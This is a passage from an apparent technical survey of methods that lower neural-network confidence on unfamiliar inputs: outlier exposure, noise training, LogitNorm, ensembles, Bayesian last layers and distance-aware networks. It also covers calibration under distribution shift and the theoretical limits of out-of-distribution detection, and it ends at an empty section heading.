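The better of two versions of CALD caught at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, but only 71% for heart disease. It raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches in four of the seven harmless shifts, but almost always raised a false alarm on a set of bank-marketing records. For these results, the researchers used known shifted data to help choose a learning rate for each dataset, though they found that a fixed rate gave similar average performance. CALD also needs a whole batch,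 so it can't check a single patient on arrival. Nguyen and colleagues say engineering errors are outside their method's scope, so their results don't show whether it would catch the wrong units and misplaced decimal points that the CEA tests imitate.

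## Training, ensembles and Bayesian methods that lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The detectors described above leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate score. Developers can also change the model so that its confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs. Some methods add unfamiliar examples to the training data or change how the network computes its probabilities. Others average the predictions of several models, which developers hope will be similar on familiar inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones.

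### Training on outliers

The most direct approach penalises confidence on unfamiliar inputs during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimise

E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

Here x is a familiar example with label y, x′ is an outlier from a separate collection, and K is the number of classes. The left-hand term is the ordinary log loss. The right-hand term is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K. With two classes, this term is 0.69 when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 2.31 when it gives one class 0.99.

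For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The researchers removed any CIFAR images from it and fine-tuned trained networks for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They then tested softmax confidence on other kinds of outlier. The average AUROC values were:

| Familiar data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
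| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| Movie reviews | 61.6 | 89.3 |

The outliers used in training don't have to resemble the ones the network meets later, but they should be varied. A network that classifies house numbers became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs after training with ordinary photographs as outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

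Outlier exposure requires some extra training but no extra computation at prediction time. The researchers chose λ so that it had a negligible effect on accuracy, though the next section describes a case where accuracy fell. The need for a large and varied collection of outliers is a bigger obstacle, because such collections are easy to find for photographs but not for patient records. The method also doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the training data. In a two-dimensional example by Rashid and colleagues, confidence fell just outside the training data and rose again further out.

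### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a similar method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), that needs no collected outliers. Half of each training batch consists of blurred noise images like those described earlier, made from the shuffled pixels of training images or from random pixels. The penalty on a noise image z is the logarithm of the model's confidence on it, max_k log p_k(z).

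A network can satisfy this penalty on the noise images it sees and still be confident about images very close to them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore penalises the worst case near each noise image:

average log loss + λ · E[ max over u of max_k log p_k(u) ]

where u ranges over all images whose pixels differ from those of z by at most 0.3. An approximate search for the worst u takes 40 gradient steps, which makes training about as expensive as adversarial training. The test used a stronger search of 200 steps. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

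| Test images | Mean confidence: ordinary / CEDA / ACET | AUROC: ordinary / CEDA / ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 / 0.946 / 0.948 | – |
| Noise | 0.825 / 0.100 / 0.100 | 82.7 / 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 / 0.985 / 0.112 | 3.5 / 3.2 / 99.9 |
| House numbers | 0.800 / 0.327 / 0.263 | 85.0 / 97.8 / 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 / 0.761 / 0.764 | 85.6 / 85.0 / 85.2 |
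| Adversarial photographs | 1.000 / 1.000 / 0.633 | 3.4 / 1.4 / 51.2 |

ACET nearly eliminated confidence on adversarial noise without raising the error rate on familiar images. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are structured much like the training images. It would therefore not help a developer worried about unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

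ACET does not remove the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data either. For CIFAR-10, it raised the median factor by which noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, so the overconfidence only began further out. ACET worked better when the scaled images were clipped to the permitted range of pixel values, reducing the share with confidence above 95% from 99.9% to 3.4%. For the house-number network, however, that share was still 50.2%.

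### Holding the logit length constant

LogitNorm changes the training loss and needs no outliers. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) splits the logit vector f into its length ‖f‖ and its direction. A network that already classifies a training example correctly can raise its confidence and lower its loss just by making this vector longer.

LogitNorm removes this incentive by computing the loss from f / (τ‖f‖), where τ is a fixed temperature. Logits of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8) / τ, so they have the same loss. The network can lower its loss only by changing the direction of its logits.

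LogitNorm adds almost no computation, but the developer has to train or fine-tune the network with the new loss. If the system also normalises the logits at prediction time, the gap between two logits can't exceed √2/τ. Confidence then can't get arbitrarily close to 1, but with τ = 0.1 a two-class network can still reach 0.9999993. If the system uses the raw logits instead, they can still grow without limit. In the eye-disease tests described earlier, LogitNorm alone left softmax confidence worse than guessing.

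### An extra class with a guarantee

Rashid and colleagues add an output for unfamiliar inputs whose logit grows faster than the others. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations h. The logit of the extra class uses their squares:

z_extra = Σ_i w_i h_i² + b, with every w_i above 0

The made-up network from the section on detectors shows the effect. Suppose that every w_i is 0.1 and b is −6:

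| Activations | Class A logit | Extra-class logit | Probability of class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 1, 1), familiar | 8 | −2.6 | 0.998 |
| (8, 8, 2, 2) | 16 | 7.6 | 0.9998 |
| (40, 0, 1, 1) | 40 | 154.2 | almost 0 |
| (40, 40, 10, 10) | 80 | 334 | almost 0 |

Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of an original class can't tend to 1 as an input grows. For that to happen, the activations would have to grow without limit, and the squared term would then overtake the class's logit. For ReLU networks, they also prove that almost any input is assigned to the extra class once it is multiplied by a large enough number.

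The same reasoning limits confidence in the original classes for every input. If r is the length of h, an ordinary logit grows at most in proportion to r, while the extra logit grows at least in proportion to r². In the example, an ordinary logit can therefore exceed the extra logit by at most √2·r − 0.1r² + 6. This bound peaks at 11, so no original class can get a probability above about 0.99998.

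Such a ceiling offers little protection near the data. Doubling the activations of a familiar input raises the probability of class A to 0.9998, and the extra class becomes the most probable only when the activations are about three times their usual size. For milder cases, the method relies on training the extra class with a collection of outliers, so it needs the same kind of data as outlier exposure. The method adds only one output to the network, and developers can fine-tune an existing network or train a new one.

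### Averaging over plausible models

All these methods end with a single set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian prediction averages over them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The posterior p(w | D) describes how plausible the weights w are given the training data D. A Bayesian prediction averages the network's predictions over all possible weights, weighted by this posterior. No one can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it by averaging the predictions of M models.

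The measures of total and epistemic uncertainty introduced earlier are also called predictive entropy and mutual information. Models that disagree without being completely certain give intermediate values (in bits):

| Two models' probabilities of death | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
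| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two patients have the same averaged prediction but different mutual information. If the training data made the 0.9 model three times as plausible as the 0.1 model, the first patient's average would be 0.7 and the mutual information would be 0.41.

Averaging can't make an ensemble more confident than its members are on average, and it lowers confidence when they favour different classes. It doesn't lower confidence when they all make the same mistake. If the third patient is unlike anyone in the training data and both models make the same wrong prediction, the mutual information is still zero. The next section covers the argument that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong test for OOD inputs.

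### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute its success to the networks reaching quite different solutions, separated by regions of weights that fit the data badly. An ensemble of M networks needs M times as much storage as a single network, and M times as much computation for training and prediction.

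Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats one network's prediction with different units switched off, takes less compute to train than an ensemble but still needs many passes for each input. The variants all stay close to one solution, so their predictions tend to differ too little. The dropout rate also affects both the strength of regularisation during training and the size of the uncertainty estimate, so a developer can't adjust one without changing the other.

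Neither method guarantees low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Their uncertainty scores level off far from the training data, but not necessarily at a high value.

Several designs try to get the benefits of an ensemble with about the same resources as one network. BatchEnsemble shares a weight matrix among its members and gives each member two short lists of multipliers, one for the rows and one for the columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need four million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs about 1,008,000. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that sharing weights this way removed most of the benefit of an ensemble. In a small network for handwritten digits, the four members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better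 results with larger networks and longer training, which Zamyatin and colleagues did not test.

### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) show in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that uncertainty about the last layer alone is enough to stop confidence from tending to 1. They use a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is narrower when small changes to the weights make the fit much worse.

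For two classes, let μ be the trained last-layer weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the distribution. The ordinary logit is μᵀh, and the confidence comes from a reduced version of it:

z = μᵀh / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh)

The square root acts as a temperature that varies by input. It is near 1 when the weights that matter for h are well determined, and it grows with the activations. Because it is always positive, z has the same sign as the ordinary logit, so the predicted class doesn't change. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, this temperature can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence.

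When the activations become very large, the numerator and the square root grow at the same rate, so z stops growing. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, however far an input is scaled up, |z| approaches a limit no greater than

‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)

where λ_min is the variance of the weights in the direction where it is smallest. Suppose there is one activation h, with a trained weight of 1. The confidence then depends on the standard deviation of that weight:

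| h | Ordinary confidence | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.815 |
| 40 | almost 1 | 0.9996 | 0.831 |
| 4,000 | almost 1 | 0.9997 | 0.831 |

With the narrower distribution, the ceiling on confidence is too high to be useful. The wider distribution gives a safe ceiling but also reduces confidence on the familiar input from 0.982 to 0.815. Developers control the spread through the prior variance, which sets how much the weights could vary before any data arrive. Kristiadi and colleagues warn that raising this variance too far makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs. More training data usually narrow the distribution, which moves the ceiling back towards 1.

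Real networks have many activations, which eases this trade-off. The distribution can be narrow in directions along which the training data vary and wide in others, so confidence falls more for an unusual combination of activations than for a typical one.

The method needs no retraining and adds little computation to each prediction. The proof covers only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues also report experiments with more than two. Gillis and Trappenberg point out a more basic limitation, that a Bayesian last layer ignores uncertainty about the activations it receives. If the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar image into ordinary-looking activations, the last layer can't detect that the image is unfamiliar.

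### Networks that preserve distance

Distance-aware networks address this limitation. Ordinary confidence reflects an input's distance from the decision boundary. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes a method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), that also uses the input's distance from the training data. SNGP makes two changes to a network.

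The first change is spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, the block's outputs for two inputs are between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times as far apart as the inputs were, so two different inputs can't end up with the same activations. But the guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

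The second change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training data. SNGP then reduces the logits according to this variance, much as the Laplace method does. The approximation uses cosines of the activations, and because cosines are bounded, the logits are bounded too.

Developers have to train the network with SNGP, but each prediction takes only one pass through it. According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which introduced the method, computing the variance adds only a small overhead. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, about level with a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. They also cite evidence that the reliability of such methods depends heavily on architecture and training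 choices.

Two related methods use distances more directly. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class, using the same decaying exponential as the RBF networks described earlier. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. It takes aleatoric uncertainty from the softmax, so the operator gets separate measures of how unfamiliar and how ambiguous an input is.

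### Calibration as the shift grows

In the standard test of these methods under shift, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019) damaged test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input categories at random. The table gives the median ECE across the damaged test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the test sets exceeded.

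| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.123 | 0.136 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on mild damage but much less well on severe damage. Ensembles were the most robust on images, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not bring a similar gain, so the advantage did not come from having more weights. On advertisements, the ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than the single network but a better Brier score.

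Applying dropout only to the last layer gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, and a variational Bayesian last layer did little better, with an upper quartile of 0.275. Ovadia and colleagues did not test the Laplace method, but their results are a reason not to assume that its guarantee about far-away inputs also helps with blurred photographs.

Newer benchmarks mostly confirm the ranking. Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test in 2026 with a different network, using only the most severe damage:

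| Method | ECE, familiar images | ECE, damaged images | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 89.3 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 88.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 92.4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 88.8 |

The ensemble was again the best method, but its ECE of 0.206 is far too high for a referral rule that depends on accurate probabilities. It was almost perfectly calibrated on familiar images, so a check on familiar data would not have revealed the problem.

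Artificially damaged inputs may not represent the changes a deployed system meets. Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles of three models on real shifts, such as new scanners and patient populations, and found that, whichever correction they applied, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) gave the best results.

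Applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it after averaging was usually better on familiar data. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members lowers confidence further, which makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident on familiar inputs but offsets its overconfidence after a shift. Adding texture photographs to the calibration data helped single models but often made ensembles worse.

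Results were similar for satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested small classifiers on top of pretrained networks as simulated cloud covered more of the scene. For one network under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left ECE essentially unchanged (0.403, compared with 0.400 without it). Ensembles of the small classifiers helped only partly. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, which is encouraging for distance-aware methods. In Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 tests, however, a Gaussian-process last layer did no better than the other last-layer methods.

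The weakness of ensembles is clearest when a model has to extrapolate. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, studied models that predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete, along with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On seven datasets, they compared familiar data with a mild shift and with a severe one, such as concrete older than any in the training data. The average shares of true values inside the intervals were:

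| Method | Familiar | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Dropout did slightly better than the ensemble here, unlike in the image tests, but no method was close to 95% under severe shift. The Gaussian process did best partly because its intervals were very wide. Its results also depended on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. On a dataset about heating buildings, changing the kernel raised the share from 0.08 to 0.48. Lawal and colleagues chose kernels by their performance on familiar data, as a developer would have to, but this did not reliably improve results under severe shift.

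The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were not wide enough. An operator could use them to decide which cases to check first, but not to judge how large an error might be. Widening the intervals by a common factor could correct this, but the operator would need labelled cases from the new conditions to calculate that factor.

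## Whether a classifier can recognise inputs from outside its training distribution

Post-hoc detectors, outlier exposure and ensembles all miss some unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that refining these methods will not solve the problem, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes has no reason to learn what sets unfamiliar inputs apart. A detector should estimate the probability that an input x is OOD:

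P(OOD | x) = π p_out(x) / (π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x))

Here π is the share of inputs that are OOD, and p_in(x) and p_out(x) measure how common x is among familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The answer depends on x only through the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), which also appeared in the rule for referring patients. Training a classifier does not estimate p_in(x) or p_out(x).

Output scores, such as softmax confidence, measure label uncertainty, or doubt about which known class is right. Feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's activations lie from familiar ones. Label uncertainty and this distance often both rise on unfamiliar inputs, which is why detectors work as well as they do. But Li and colleagues show that both kinds of score fail in ordinary cases.

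### When unfamiliar inputs have familiar features

In one test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) with 95% accuracy, then gave it images of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than the 50 expected from guessing.

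To estimate how much of a detector's error comes from such overlap, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the penultimate activations of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. They tested it on new images from the same two groups, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets: textures, photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), and a harder set from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), whose classes don't overlap in meaning with ImageNet's 1,000.

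Li and colleagues treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses these activations. The limit also applies to output scores, because the network computes its logits from the same activations. On the harder images, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. The limit is only approximate, because the oracle's boundary is flat and a detector with a curved one might do better.

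Detectors can also fail when the activations do contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in which activations vary, most of which may be unrelated to the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD activations, choosing the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the Vision Transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

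A developer needs examples of the unfamiliar inputs to repeat this step, and examples of the wrong kind can make detection worse. For one transformer, the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD lowered the AUROC on textures and on iNaturalist.

### When the outputs mislead

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, although the dataset records only one. A network should be unsure how to label such a photograph, even though it comes from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used output scores to distinguish these images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60. The opposite error occurred with striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. The networks were as confident about the stripes as about familiar images, so detection was close to chance.

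The problem was not limited to a few awkward classes. Over 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy all averaged above 60%. Some of the results for softmax confidence, in per cent, were:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 71.0 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 70.3 |
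| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| ViT-G/14 with DINOv2 | 56.2 | 48.0 | 44.8 |

The last network is a very large Vision Transformer, pretrained on internet-scale data with a method called DINOv2 that needs no labels.

Li and colleagues found similar failures in BART, a language model they tested after it was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector based on softmax confidence accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions, and 82.6% from one based on questions about Wikipedia. The caption result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because that dataset uses the same three labels, so the model could be right about many of its pairs and a user might not want them flagged.

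### Do the usual remedies help?

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers, improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets that Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the accuracy of their ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, by more than 10 points on images of the same classes that came from other sources or had been corrupted. The network became less accurate on images like those it was trained on, too.

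Hendrycks and colleagues reported a negligible effect on accuracy, but they fine-tuned a trained network for ten epochs, whereas Li and colleagues trained with outliers for 100 epochs. The choice of outliers may also matter, because they came from ImageNet, which also supplied many of the images in two of the three test sets. The network may therefore have learned to give low confidence to anything that looked like an ImageNet photograph.

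Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, because they look more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

A different problem with epistemic uncertainty is that it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. Networks trained on more pictures of cats and dogs agree with each other more, but they are no less likely to encounter an aeroplane. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. Its OOD detection got worse as they added training data, approaching that of an ordinary network.

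The standard deviation of a weight usually shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so 25 times as much data would divide it by five. In the earlier example of a Bayesian last layer with one activation, that would be enough to raise the confidence at an activation of 40 from 0.831 to 0.9996.

But more familiar data removes high epistemic uncertainty only for unfamiliar inputs that activate the same features as familiar ones, as the dogs did. If a unit outputs zero for every familiar input, no amount of familiar data narrows the distribution of its weights, so an unfamiliar input that switches the unit on will still produce high epistemic uncertainty.

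Larger models and more varied pretraining help, as the table shows. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected unfamiliar images better. But the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5% even for the largest network, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle. Networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection did much better on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from that collection. Pretraining may therefore help most when it has included the classes that count as unfamiliar.

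### Why a model of the familiar data is not enough

Another method trains a model to estimate p_in(x) directly and flags inputs with a low density, but this gives only one of the two densities in the ratio. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging values with low density under the exact familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 85.5. A badly wrong model of that distribution, centred far below 0, reaches 92.1 because it ranks larger values as more unfamiliar.

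The wrong model scores higher only because the unfamiliar values lie above the familiar ones. If the unfamiliar values were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 7.9, while the exact model would still score 85.5. An accurate density model is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't the best detector for any particular kind of unfamiliar input.

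Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a reading is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that its density is the same everywhere. If a hospital stores the square of the reading instead, the density becomes nine times as high for a patient with a reading of 0.1 as for one with 0.9, even though the patients are the same. The ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) doesn't change, because squaring the reading multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

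Experiments also show that a model can fit familiar data well and still detect unfamiliar data poorly. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted ImageNet activations progressively worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), a density model that used log-likelihood to detect damaged ImageNet images scored an AUROC of 25.8, far below the 50 expected from random guessing.

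Some researchers instead test for typicality, which means checking whether an input has the properties that most familiar inputs have. They must choose which properties to check. For example, in a bell-shaped distribution with thousands of dimensions, the centre has the highest density, but almost every sample lies far from it. The centre is therefore atypical in its length but typical in the average of its coordinates.

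In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled basis for detection and not just a patch for density models. This agrees with the formula at the start of the section, but a developer who uses the ratio must still assume something about p_out.

### Which assumptions make detection possible?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) began the work in learning theory on when ID data alone is enough for OOD detection, and their *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) expanded it. They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm whose error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible as it receives more ID data, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that the theory allows.

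No detector can work for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Suppose 10% of familiar patients at each of two hospitals have a high reading on a blood test. No unfamiliar patient has a high reading at the first hospital, but all of them do at the second. The training data contain only familiar patients, so they are the same for both hospitals, and the detector makes the same decisions in each. If it accepts high readings, it misses every unfamiliar patient at the second hospital. If it flags them, it rejects a tenth of the familiar patients at the first without catching any unfamiliar ones by doing so.

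Even when ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, OOD detection is not always learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even at 32 by 32 pixels there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible colour images. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work universally.

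Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a less pessimistic view by relaxing the definition. Fang and colleagues required one sample size that is sufficient for every allowed distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider algorithms that keep collecting data until they have enough, however long that takes for a particular distribution. Their main results all assume no overlap:

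| Further assumption | Sample size can vary | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| ID or OOD inputs have a density that changes smoothly, within known limits | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| The ID region is convex (two or more variables) | Impossible | Impossible |
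| The ID region is convex and ID inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible |

Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, except for one value, and every unfamiliar input has that value. No finite sample of familiar inputs is enough to identify the missing value. This case also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a sufficiently simple family.

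Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this lower bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts every input is wrong 10% of the time.

Suppose every unfamiliar input is known to be more than a distance d from every familiar one. A detector that accepts an input only if it is within d of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar inputs as the training examples fill the familiar region. This is the k-nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of d. It may need a huge amount of data. If ten steps are needed to cover the range of each variable, two variables give 100 cells to fill and 14 give 100 trillion, although real data usually occupy only a small fraction of them.

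The theory also helps to explain the failures that Li and colleagues observed. The detector needs a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the space where it measures distance. Photographs of dogs and cats need not overlap as images, but a network can remove the gap between them if the difference doesn't help with its training task. Training without labels doesn't necessarily preserve the gap either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of training methods, label-free detection must fail if the training objective is independent of the labels that define the familiar classes.

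### Is origin the right thing to detect?

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) is the published response closest to the argument of Li and colleagues, and it supports much of what they found. Across 19 settings with images, documents and text, an oracle, here a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples, reached AUROC values between 87 and 100, and no detector without such examples matched it. The difference between an oracle and a detector therefore partly measures how much it helps to know which OOD inputs to look for.

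Balachandran also found that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. On one document benchmark, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6 because the "unfamiliar" class, memos, had been in its training data. Removing the memos and retraining the network raised it to 91.1. This mistake doesn't seem to explain poor results in general, because a check for it flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard for other reasons.

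A more basic objection is that safety depends on whether a prediction is wrong, not on where the input came from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should flag the inputs that a model misclassifies. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images moderately, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A perfect detector of brightened images would therefore reject about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

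Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector for two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. These tests contained many unfamiliar images, so the share missed could be much higher in practice if such images are rarer. For example, if 1% of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes and the network is wrong on 5% of the rest, a perfect detector catches 100 errors and misses 495, or 83% of the total.

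The monitors that were best at finding OOD inputs were not always the best at finding errors. One simple improvement was to set up a monitor without the training examples that the network had misclassified. For a monitor based on bounding boxes, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction between scope and distribution to camera-based aircraft landing.

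This objection doesn't answer Li and colleagues' criticism of detectors when inputs belong to new classes, since every prediction is then wrong. But it gives detectors another use. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* proposes using them to catch changes in familiar kinds of input that make a network less accurate. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, this reduced the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

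Current detectors may be better at detecting a change of style than a new kind of object. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that they react more strongly to a drawing of a known object, for example, than to a photograph of a new one, even when the images are about equally far from ImageNet. Li and colleagues are more doubtful that detectors can notice changes of style, because developers design networks to give the same answer despite them. A network that copes better with images from a new scanner, for instance, will show less sign of the change in its outputs.

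Checking inputs in batches makes this kind of change easier to detect. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), a method that compares 100 images at a time distinguished CIFAR-10 almost perfectly from a newer collection of the same classes. A batch combines weak evidence from many inputs. It also provides unlabelled examples from the new distribution, so the impossibility results, which assume that the algorithm learns only from in-distribution data, don't apply directly.

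Known kinds of shift are easier still, because developers can test for them directly. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle system approved only for use in Germany. If half of out-of-scope uses happen abroad and a location check catches 99% of those, it catches at least 49.5% of the total. The study finds no reasonable way to justify such a figure for a general detector, because no dataset represents everything the system might encounter.

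### What capturing extreme activations can and cannot fix

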